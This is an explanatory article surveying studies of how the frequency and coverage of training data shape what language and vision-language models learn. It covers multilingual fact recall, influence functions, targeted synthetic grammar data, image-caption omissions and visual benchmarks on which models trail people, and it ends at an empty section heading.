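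Most pictures show a combination of things, and a model may know two concepts well but have few examples of them together. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that frequency predicts performance on new combinations too. Common words meet often by chance, though, so a raw count of pairs partly repeats the count of single words. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates the two with pointwise mutual information:

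pmi(*c*₁, *c*₂) = log [ *p*(*c*₁, *c*₂) / (*p*(*c*₁) *p*(*c*₂)) ]

where *p* is the share of captions that contain a word or a pair of words. Two words that each occur in 1% of captions would appear together in 0.01% of them by chance. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10, and the pair is more common than its parts would suggest.

### The same facts in twelve languages

Rare facts differ from common facts in more than frequency, which makes the effect of frequency hard to isolate. Comparing the same facts across languages avoids part of this problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked the open model OLMo-7B the same 1,197 questions, such as where the capital of France is, in 12 languages. Most of the model's training data is English, and the number of documents that state a given fact varies enormously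 between languages.

English accuracy reached about 80% after roughly 200 billion tokens of training and hardly improved after that, while accuracy in most other languages stayed far lower. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. In Russian, the model answered almost perfectly once a fact appeared in more than a thousand documents. This pattern would not have appeared if the model had stored facts independently of language.

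A correlation of 0.93 describes the average over many facts of similar frequency. Predicting whether the model knew a single fact was harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cut-off that best separated known facts from unknown ones. The best cut-off classified between 60% (Spanish) and 84% (Greek) of facts correctly. In English it was right for 82%, but the model knew about 80% of the English facts, so guessing "known" every time would have done nearly as well.

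The exceptions show transfer between languages. In Catalan, the model correctly answered 384 questions that fell below the cut-off, almost a third of the total, compared with only 7 in English. The researchers trace most of these correct answers to facts that are common in English. Transfer was limited and mainly helped with kinds of facts that involve names. It depended more on a language's alphabet than on its history. The model stopped improving early in Greek, which is related to English, but kept improving with training in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters. A name such as Paris has the same spelling in English and French, so the model can use what it learns from one in the other. The shared spelling also means that the two languages share a count, which makes the frequencies for languages with Latin script less exact.

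The comparison uses the same facts in every language, but the model doesn't know every language equally well. Someone who knows the capital of France may still fail a question in Korean because they read Korean badly, and OLMo-7B had far less Korean to learn from. The gap between languages therefore reflects both a shortage of documents about a fact and a shortage of text in the language as a whole. Both are gaps in coverage, but the study can't separate their effects. The trend within each language is less affected by this problem.

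### Word sequences that occur nowhere

Models depend heavily on frequency, but they probably do more than look things up, because even ordinary questions often contain wording that is absent from their training data. For *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the open RedPajama models and searched the index for every short sequence in three sets of questions. In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 21.1% of four-token sequences and 44.4% of five-token sequences did not occur in the corpus. These sequences can be very short, since the word "Manifesto" alone takes up three tokens. The missing ones were often ordinary, such as "asked king to send him".

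So a model regularly has to handle wording that is new to it, and the RedPajama models still answered many of the questions. Models therefore can't simply be stores of memorised sentences. This is weaker evidence about coverage in the broader sense. There are so many possible five-token sequences that any corpus will lack many sensible ones, and the fact a question asks for may well be in the corpus in other words.

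The study mainly tested whether such counts can warn of hallucinations, meaning false answers. It used AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5. The frequency of the question's wording in the corpus had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two sets of open factual questions, but was no better than chance on CoQA, where the model receives a passage containing the answer. The probability the model gave to its answer was consistently a better signal.

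Combining the two kinds of signal helped somewhat. One classifier's accuracy at separating false answers from correct ones rose from 76% to 78% on TriviaQA and from 55% to 73% on NQ-Open. On NQ-Open, however, a simple cut-off on the model's own probability already reached 64%, and the results varied a good deal from run to run. The counts were partly detecting a formatting fault, in which the model printed the "Q:" of its prompt instead of an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the counts as weak predictors on their own, which seems right.

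### Procedures in the data

For a factual question, the relevant data is a document that contains the answer. For a reasoning problem it may be something else. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did not decide in advance which documents were relevant. They estimated how much each document had contributed to an answer, using a technique called influence functions. The ideal measurement would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the two versions, which is far too expensive to do millions of times. Influence functions approximate the result from gradients. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, slightly simplified, the influence of document *z* on answer *q* is

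*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *L* is the model's error and *H* describes how the error surface curves. Without *H*, this is the overlap between two gradients that determines whether training on one kind of material helps with another. A high score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely.

Ruis and colleagues scored five million training documents by how much each influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models, from the company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the five million.

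Each factual question depended on its own set of influential documents, but a document that helped with one mathematical problem usually helped with others of the same type. For problems about finding the slope of a line between two points, the most influential documents included worked formulas and computer code for calculating it. Across all the mathematical questions, code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents.

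If this is right, one document that explains how to calculate a slope covers every slope problem, and counting how often a particular problem occurs will underestimate what a model can do. The result also suggests that models are strong in mathematics and programming partly because the web contains many worked procedures for both.

This may be compatible with the arithmetic results, even though a general procedure for multiplication should work as well for 23 as for 24. GPT-J answered immediately, while Cohere's models wrote out their steps. Ruis and colleagues also chose only tasks on which a model was already at least 80% accurate, so their study describes how models reason when they have mastered a task. The failures that Razeghi and McCoy found may come from tasks that the models had only partly learned.

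Sindlinger and colleagues raise the larger doubt, which is about the method. They object that earlier studies of this kind never verified that the high-scoring documents have the properties that matter for the answer. A document could score well because it shares some other feature with the question. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact or point of grammar, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The documents picked out were relevant on average, but often for reasons other than containing the fact or grammar in question. This result supports the broad contrast between facts and procedures, but calls for caution about any single document on a list.

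### What the counts can miss

Researchers can only estimate frequencies in the training data of closed models. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the kind of web text OpenAI used, and scaled up the counts. This method is reasonable for web text because public corpora agree closely with one another. That agreement gives no information about licensed books, private data or material a developer generated specially for training.

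A count can be wrong even when the corpus is open. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their software had marked as relevant. Of these, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% only mentioned both names. Such errors add noise, which tends to make the relationship between counts and accuracy look weaker than it is.

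Exact matching has the opposite fault, because it overlooks paraphrases. *LUMOS* (2026), which searches the whole pretraining mix of the open model OLMo 2 for exact strings, defines rare entities as those that appear exactly once. A person who appears once under a full name and fifty times under a nickname could therefore be classed as rare. Models can also work out a fact that no document states. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), by Christoph and colleagues, notes that text about other facts may contain enough information to answer a question or make a good guess. For example, a model with no document about someone's place of birth can still guess it from the surname. Sindlinger and colleagues report that some models recalled facts for which the corpus had no match.

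How often a word appears in image captions doesn't necessarily match how often the thing it names appears in the images. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) counted words in captions and found that objects, colours and food come up more often than mental states or moral judgments. It notes that this could reflect what the pictures show, what vocabulary exists or what people choose to mention, and that the counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

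The most serious confound is that rare things may be harder. The word "contempt" is rarer than "happiness", for example, but people may also find contempt harder to recognise in a face. Kandpal and colleagues checked for this with human answers to their factual questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models did worst. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the check shows that rare questions are easy to look up, not that they are easy to remember. Models given the right paragraph also did better on rarer questions in that study. In *NanoKnow*, however, models given supporting text were still more accurate on frequent answers. Either rare questions are somewhat harder, or models read more accurately about things they already know. Counting existing text cannot show which, because nobody assigned the frequencies at random.

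## Experiments that change the training data

To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers have to set the frequency themselves. They train two models with the same design, number of tokens and settings, but on different text. Both models answer the same test questions, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in their scores. Kandpal and colleagues did this for facts by removing documents from the training data. Adding the missing text tests the coverage explanation more directly.

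Such an experiment can still mislead. If the total amount of text stays fixed, new text has to replace old text. The new text is also often written by another language model, and may be cleaner than the average web page. Researchers therefore need a control model trained on the same amount of new text without the relevant content. Scores can also differ by chance, because two runs on identical data can start from different random parameters. Repeating every run would help, but pretraining is expensive, so researchers mostly use small models and do each run only once.

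A weakness may also have a cause unrelated to the data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese company Baidu whose score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 47% after further pretraining. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The training program had ignored errors on the token that marks the end of a text, so the model did not learn when to stop. Fixing this raised the score from 25 to 66 with the same data.

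In their second case, Li and colleagues found that the data did matter. They identified the combinations of mathematical operations a model failed at and chose training examples that used them, keeping the amount of data and the training method fixed. They then gave the model 128 attempts at each problem from a competition for American school students, which has 30 problems a year. The number it solved at least once rose from two (6.67%) to eight (26.67%) on the 2025 problems, and from none to eight on the 2026 problems.

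### Grammar lessons for a small model

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on English grammar. They used the BLiMP test, which covers 67 grammatical patterns. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

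They trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text, going through the text 20 times. It averaged a respectable 74.8% on the whole test but, like the 15-puzzle solver, failed in specific cases, scoring below 50% on nine patterns. On the worst pattern it scored 20.9%, which means that it usually preferred the incorrect sentence. An example of this pattern is "Only the guests that Anna invited have ever complained". Moving "only" next to "Anna" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because nothing in the main clause then licenses "ever".

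For each of the nine patterns, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model from scratch and replaced 1% of the web text with a million synthetic tokens. To produce the synthetic text, they gave a much larger language model a template for the pattern, a genre and a few words to include, and prompted it to write a natural passage containing a sentence that fit the template. Most of each passage was ordinary writing, so only about 3,000 sentences in the million tokens showed the pattern. At 20 tokens per sentence, they would make up 0.06% of the training text. For a control model, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with random synthetic text. They also tried smaller amounts of targeted text.

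| Pattern, or an example of it | Web text only | 1% random text | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" placed so that it allows "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "There" with words such as "every" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| "What" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| "Ever" in a question | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
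| "It's herself that Maria blamed" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Question with a clause as its subject | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| "You read which book?" | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| "Which" question with clauses joined by "and" | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| "The actresses who met Alice praised themselves" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

Eight of the nine patterns improved with 1% of targeted text. But two of the eight stayed below 50% and two others ended barely above it, so the model clearly learned only four.

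Renduchintala and Bhatia report no repeated runs, and some scores moved a lot without any targeted text. For example, the model trained with extra "there" sentences scored 45.4% on the "only" pattern, more than double the original score. But they list every model's score on every pattern, so each targeted model can be compared with ten others. On all eight patterns that improved, the targeted model scored highest of the eleven. If the targeted text made no difference, this would happen about one time in eleven for each pattern, so luck is a very poor explanation for eight out of nine.

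For the pattern with "herself", a 0.01% share of targeted text contained about 30 examples and raised the score to 72.3%. No model trained without targeted text scored above 50.8% on this pattern, so the effect is probably real. A hundred times more targeted text added less than seven points. For the "only" pattern, the two smaller amounts of targeted text gave scores within the range of models trained without it, so they may have had no effect.

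The ninth pattern did not improve at any dose tested. In the sentence about the actresses, the model has to choose "themselves" over "herself" even though "Alice" is closer to the verb. The researchers suspect that this nearby noun misleads the model and that it may need many more examples. They did not test larger doses, so the network's design or size could equally be the cause.

For some patterns, more ordinary text is a poor substitute for targeted text. The small targeted model scored 78.9% on the "herself" pattern, while Llama-3 70B, a Meta model with over 500 times as many parameters and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text, scored 49.6%. GPT-2 Small trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, a hundred times the original amount, scored only 36.2%. But on the "only" pattern, the same increase in ordinary text raised the score from 20.9% to 57.8%, most of the improvement that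 targeted text achieved. Llama-3 70B also did better than the small targeted model on the "there" pattern.

The network stayed the same throughout, so its design can't have made the eight improved patterns impossible to learn. It is less certain that a shortage of examples caused the original failures. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not count how often the patterns occur in web text, which is difficult for grammar. The extra examples could also have corrected a misleading habit the model had learned from common sentences. This would help explain why some scores were far below 50%, and why the score on the pattern with "herself" rose and then fell during longer training on ordinary text. The templates for the new sentences also followed the test's patterns, so the experiment is better evidence about those patterns than about grammar in general.

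### Wider data and narrower data

Developers who want a higher test score can add training data that resembles the test. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for gains on targeted tests without comparable improvement elsewhere. They expect data that covers more subjects, tasks and formats to improve a model's abilities more broadly than data aimed at benchmarks.

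To test this, they trained several versions of a model with 600 million parameters, each on about 1.2 trillion tokens. The baseline used varied text throughout. In a second version, the first half of training used only a tenth of the varied text, repeated ten times. In a third, another language model had rewritten the text for the first half in simpler, more common words and converted computer programs into a single programming language. Both versions returned to the varied text for the second half. Another version used the baseline's data but a different schedule for the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the parameters.

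The comparison uses a statistic called α, which summarises the pattern of numbers in each of a model's weight matrices. Researchers commonly associate values between 2 and 6 with a well-trained network. At the end of training, 78.6% of the matrices were in this range for the baseline, 81.3% for the version with repeated text and 77.2% for the version with simplified text. Zou and colleagues conclude that a model largely recovers from repetition, but that a loss of variety has lasting effects.

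The evidence for lasting traces is weak. Each model has 32 layers of seven matrices, so a difference of 1.4 percentage points is about three matrices out of 224. The baseline's figure varied by more than that between saved copies, and changing the learning rate lowered it to 61.2%. Comparisons of individual layers show somewhat clearer differences. But Zou and colleagues report no test scores for these models, so the experiment doesn't establish that narrow data raised benchmark scores or harmed other abilities.

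Zou and colleagues also compared three finished multimodal models derived from the same language model. AndesVL was about as good as the other two at reading documents but scored 27% on a set of visual mathematics problems, while the others scored 52% and 54%. Training aimed at document tests could produce this pattern of scores, but the three models differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

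A separate experiment on duplicated instructions did report test scores. About 75% of the instructions in a multimodal training set were duplicates within the same example, and the researchers removed the extra copies but kept the task content. Average scores rose in four of five groups of tests. The largest rise, of 11 points on business language tasks, came almost entirely from one keyword test. Removing duplicates may be worthwhile, but the experiment doesn't test the main claim about coverage, because the subjects and tasks stayed the same.

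### Captions that leave out the obvious

For pictures, the problem begins with what people choose to write in captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of 37 people standing behind a playing field. Someone posting it online would probably write something like "at the game today!", because friends can see the people and mainly want to know the occasion. Hardly anyone would write that the photo shows 37 people behind a field.

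A program then collects the picture and its caption for a training set. Models such as CLIP learn by matching the pictures in a batch to their captions. The word "game" will often be enough to identify the right picture. Since the caption contains no number, it doesn't directly teach the model to count. Even a caption with a number may teach little about counting, because the model can usually find the match without it. After millions of such examples, the model can recognise a game but may not be able to count the people at it.

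Kamath and colleagues used linguistics to predict that image captions would omit four kinds of information: positions, counts, what is absent, and what happened before or after. People generally say only as much as the listener needs. A caption such as "a cat left of a dog" would make the position seem important, and "there are no parrots" would be a strange caption for a picture of a cat and a dog.

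Kamath and colleagues searched for relevant words in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 1.7% of captions state a count of something visible, 0.2% describe a relation in time, 0.1% describe a position, and 0.1% describe an absence. The word "black" appears in 3.2%. These captions are a small share of the collection, but even 0.1% of two billion is two million. They argue that relations also need more examples than colours do, because black looks similar on shoes and on a horse, while a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

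More captions of the same kind mostly did not help. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained on between 80 million and two billion images. Recognition of ordinary objects improved steeply with scale, but performance on positions and before-and-after questions did not improve. Counting improved so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The error on absent features stayed at about 87% because the models largely failed to account for the word "not".

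Captions from other languages did not help either. An OpenCLIP model whose training data included translated captions did worse than the English-only model on three of the four tests. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that speakers of all languages omit the same things. They may be right, but a shared omission would not explain why the model's counting score fell from 43% to 23%. The counting pictures came from the English collection, so the English-only model may have had an advantage.

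The researchers then asked paid workers to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. One set of instructions came from COCO, a widely used image dataset, and another asked for counts, positions, absences, and earlier or later events. Captions that gave a count rose from 23 with the COCO instructions to 39 with the more specific ones. Those that gave a position rose from 8 to 14, those that mentioned an absence from 2 to 52, and those that mentioned an earlier or later event from 2 to 44. So people can describe these things when asked, but usually leave them out by habit.

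Longer captions only partly solved the problem. When workers had to write at least 50 words, the shares of captions with counts and positions roughly doubled, but none mentioned absences or what happened before or after. Captions written by language models have a different fault, which is inaccuracy. GPT-4 wrote much of the training data for LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, and was told to include counts and positions, but many of its statements about them were wrong.

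Kamath and colleagues tested whether better data improves counting by briefly training LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. Counting examples made up 39% of the data in one version and 6.9% in the control version. The model scored 49.8% before this training, 50.7% after training on the control data, and 54.4% after training on the data with more counting. People score 100%. The 3.7-point difference between the two versions is about 19 of the 507 test pictures. The extra counting examples were questions with answers, not ordinary captions.

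This is a small improvement, and one short round of training can't show what would happen if captions had included counts from the start. Kamath and colleagues could not afford that experiment. They cite three earlier projects that improved counting or spatial skills by collecting data for the purpose, so it is plausible that such captions help. Several later models score above 90% on the group's test of positions, but those models' developers keep some or all of the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from better captions.

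### What text teaches about sight and touch

A multimodal model's knowledge of pictures comes only partly from captions. Developers often start with a language model trained only on text and connect a vision encoder to it afterwards. Han, Tong and colleagues studied what the text-only training contributes in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025). They trained more than a hundred models on different mixtures of text, then gave them the same kind of visual training with the same pictures. Any difference between the models in the main experiments therefore had to come from the text or from chance.

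Most of these models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. Sixteen of them each trained on a single kind of text. Models trained on computer code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about art and food did best on a group of tests that included counting and spatial understanding. Code contains few descriptions of pictures, so its benefit suggests that some skills transfer from text to vision.

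Han and colleagues then varied the proportions. Adding text that involves reasoning kept improving the visual scores until it made up about 75% of the mixture. A little text describing the visible world helped, but the benefit levelled off quickly. The best mixture in a wider search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. But average scores in that search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the researchers used the same random seed throughout, so the precise proportions deserve little weight.

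The experiments separate visual reasoning from perception, the ability to pick up what is in the picture. Adding reasoning text improved results on the reasoning tests with three different vision encoders, while perception results varied by encoder. Removing the visual training examples aimed at perception lowered scores most on tests of reading text and charts and on general questions about images. If a model has trouble seeing a detail, changing the encoder or the picture data is therefore more likely to help than adding text.

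The evidence for a general reasoning skill is weaker than the paper's language suggests. In one test, the researchers asked models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code in the training text rose from zero to 100%, the share of logically sound explanations rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%, while the explanations became over six times longer. Models can also answer some visual questions from the wording alone, so a model that has learned more from text may score higher without getting better at interpreting images.

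A larger trial gave mixed support. It compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The first used a mixture chosen for language tests, and the second used one with more reasoning text. The second scored 38.6% on the visual tests overall, compared with 37.3% for the first, but it led by only 0.3 points on the group that includes counting and spatial understanding. Its largest gain was on general questions about images, which Han and colleagues associate more with perception, so this gain fits poorly with their account of how reasoning text helps.

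A model's knowledge of words could lack information from touch or movement even if its knowledge of pictures is good. Psychologists have measured this kind of knowledge in people. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes the Lancaster norms, for which 3,500 people rated how strongly they associate nearly 40,000 English words with six kinds of perception, such as hearing and touch, and with actions of five parts of the body. "Kick", for instance, should score high for the foot and low for taste.

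*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from language models. The models agreed with people most on features that do not depend on the senses or the body, less on sensory features, and least on features of movement. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual features. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, since pictures contain information about how things look but very little about how it feels to move a leg.

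The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, because developers change much else between one model and the next. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023), an earlier study of the same question, also linked GPT-4's improved ratings to its visual training, but the images may not be the only cause. Training two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, would be a better test.

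It is also unclear whether the models lack the information or only fail to express it as ratings. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training them on part of the Lancaster data. The models may already have held much of the relevant information and needed practice with the scale, or the ratings may have supplied what was missing. In either case, human ratings gave them a way to learn about bodily experience from text, though rating an action word correctly is far from being able to perform the action.

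### From small models to frontier ones

Developers sometimes report similar effects in their largest models, but without a control. Karpathy has attributed GPT-4's improvement at chess over its predecessor to chess games that OpenAI added to the training data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) supports part of this account, confirming that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games. These were limited to games by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player.

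But OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-4 trained without the added chess games, and its technical report omits the model's size and the details of its data and training. The games are a very plausible cause of the improvement, because a written chess game is a sequence of moves and therefore ideal for next-token prediction. How much they contributed is unknown, since the new model may also have been larger or better trained.

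Some conclusions from small models should hold for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. If GPT-2 Small can learn a grammatical pattern from a few thousand sentences, larger networks of the same general type can very probably learn it too. The small experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that this kind of network cannot learn such patterns. A failure in a small model is harder to interpret, because a larger model may be able to represent rules that the small one could not.

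The amounts of data are much less likely to carry over. In the grammar experiment, about 30 examples in 100 million tokens were enough to change the result for one pattern. Keeping the same proportion in a collection of 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 million examples. A large model might need far fewer, since larger models often learn more from each example, or 30 examples might have no effect among so much other data. Renduchintala and Bhatia did not try the method on larger models, so their results don't show how many examples a large model would need.

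Short training runs can also rank two data mixtures in the wrong order. In the larger trial by Han and colleagues, the model with more reasoning text was behind on language tests for the first 600 billion tokens, then overtook the other and finished with 65.5% against 64.7%. Stopping at 50 billion tokens, as the researchers did in their earlier comparison of the two mixtures, would have made the other mixture look slightly better for language.

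Frontier models have also had much more post-training, and their developers may already have filled many of the gaps that researchers find in open datasets. A gap in LAION is thus only weak evidence of a gap in the private data behind a current commercial model. The most useful experiment would train two frontier-scale models that differ only in whether their data includes examples of one specific skill. Few organisations besides the leading developers could afford this, and a developer that knew how to fix a weakness would have little commercial reason to train a second model without the fix.

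## How well models see, compared with people

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model on different data, but they can show it pictures and compare its answers with people's. The best models do very well on some kinds of picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a widely used test with about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, many of them about charts and diagrams. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models are also close to the maximum on a harder version of MMMU and on CharXiv, a test of chart reading.

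Such scores depend only partly on vision. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model reached 42.9% on MMMU without any pictures. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that, for many questions of this type, a complete enough description in words would work as well as the picture. For example, an engineer could solve a circuit problem over the phone if someone described the components and how they connect.

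Models are less reliable on scientific images, even when they have tools to run code and inspect the images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of 161 tasks (64%) correctly on all three attempts.

Telling the time from a clock face takes much less education but more precise vision. In its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI put the best model's score on ClockBench at 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached two thirds, still more than 20 points below the human score.

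Reading an analog clock requires precision. The minute hand moves six degrees a minute and the hour hand half a degree. At 10:10, the minute hand is at 60 degrees, measured clockwise from the 12, and the hour hand is at 305 degrees. A model that mixes up the two hands will read the time as about 1:51. A clock showing 1:51 has its hands within five degrees of the same two positions, so the mistake is hard to detect from the angles alone, and the model has to identify which hand is shorter.

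### Four tests that people find easy

Four tests published in 2026 consist of questions that adults rarely get wrong. In January, Chen and colleagues released BabyVision, which they based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, so it includes mazes, paper folding and spot-the-difference puzzles. In July, Zhang and colleagues released ActiveVision, whose tasks require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as tracing a rope through a tangle. Humanity's Sixth Sense followed in October, with questions about what a photograph or video implies but doesn't show. In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) published HumanSightBench, whose questions range from counting and colours to reading charts and signs.

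| Test | Questions | People | Best model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 388 | 94.1% (16 adults) | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% |
| ActiveVision | 85 | 96.1% (3 participants) | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 93.1% (20 annotators) | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | No overall score | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% with three tries |

These scores come from the original papers and can't be compared between rows, because the questions, models and scoring rules differ. Zhang and colleagues tested no model from the GPT-6 family, so GPT-5.5's 10.6% is not a current record. Three participants are too few to establish a human average, but each scored at least 94.1%, and no plausible average would close the 85-point gap.

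Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of their questions to schoolchildren aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and 20 points on a test this short is only four questions, so the results are at best a rough guide to the "age" of a model's vision.

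### Tracing, counting and comparing

One BabyVision picture shows a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core. A tangle of lines connects them to three coloured bins, and the task is to say which bin each item goes into. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow and the apple core's to the green. Gemini 3 Pro confidently described the cup's line as curving down the left side and along the bottom to the green bin. It got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the model switching lines at a crossing.

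ActiveVision has three tasks in which the model must list, in order, the points, colours or lines that a path meets. In 18 runs with various models and settings, Zhang and colleagues got no completely correct lists. Most lists went wrong within the first two steps. These results are worse than occasional mistakes would produce, since a model that made a mistake at one step in ten would still correctly list about half of the shortest paths, which have six steps.

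Another ActiveVision task is to count the enclosed regions in a network. One picture shows beads joined by strands on a background of cobblestones. GPT-5.5, working with tools that let it write and run its own image-processing code, chose a sensible method. For a connected network with *V* beads and *E* strands, Euler's formula gives

enclosed regions = *E* − *V* + 1

The picture has 68 beads and 77 strands, so the answer is 10. Because of the texture of the cobblestones, the program detected only 56 beads and 67 strands, and the model answered 12. The model correctly applied a theorem that most adults have never heard of, but it used the wrong counts. In two other examples, a maze and a path through coloured zones, Zhang and colleagues argue that a glance at the marked-up picture the model had just produced would have revealed its mistake.

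Counting is also the models' weakest ability in HumanSightBench. GPT-6 Astra got 27.5% of the counting questions right in at least one of three tries, and no other model did better. In one picture, models had to count the rings of the same colour as a marked ring, and the correct answer was 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered 20, 18 and 16. In ActiveVision, models generally undercounted, and the shortfall grew with the number of objects.

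GPT-5.5 failed differently when comparing two pictures. On two spot-the-difference tasks, at its three highest reasoning settings, it kept answering that the pictures were the same, missing every real difference and never reporting a false one. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a safe default for a model that can't make out the details.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum improved accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost of each question rose almost a hundredfold. The model also scored 2.4% with the picture removed, so without reasoning it got no measurable benefit from the picture.

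ActiveVision has only five questions per task, which limits what one can conclude about any single task. A model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly would still score zero on a task 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but it may have some ability at one or more of them.

The pictures are also artificial. A program drew each puzzle, so the researchers knew the exact answer, and an image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic scene. The generator could have added or removed a loop of rope, but people's answers nearly always matched the original drawings, so this can't have happened often.

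### Seeing what a picture implies

Guo and colleagues designed their test to measure more than eyesight. They rejected any question that could be answered from a close-up of the relevant part of the picture, and any that required special expertise. Three rounds of review reduced 3,466 proposed questions to 522, 288 about images and 234 about videos.

One question is whether a diver in an underwater photograph can see a black fish just above the tallest coral. GPT-6 Astra answered that the fish was in front of the diver, with a clear line of sight between them. But the diver is swimming to the right, and the fish is behind. The model's answer went wrong at the first of two steps: noticing which way the diver faces, and then working out what someone facing that way could see.

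Another question was whether the "T" in a Wal-Mart sign would hit a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra incorrectly answered yes because the two were vertically aligned. This looks like an error that Guo and colleagues often found, in which a model treats things that line up in the picture as if they lined up in space.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. It attributed 53% to perception errors, in which the model misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction someone faced. Another 41% came from missing or misreading something the scene only implied, such as a person's intention. Only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

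These shares are approximate because Claude Opus 5 judged from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. The first two categories are also hard to separate. In about half of the 41%, the model "missed the decisive cue", and many such cues are visible. If all of these cases counted as perception, its share would be nearly 75%. The small share for reasoning is more reliable, but the researchers had excluded questions that need calculation or expert knowledge, so few questions required hard reasoning.

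The wording of the questions evidently reveals little about the answers. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures and videos. They told the model not to guess in that run, so it might have scored higher by guessing. But it got only four questions right on all three attempts, and several of the lucky answers sampled in the paper were to questions with only two options.

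### How fast the scores are rising

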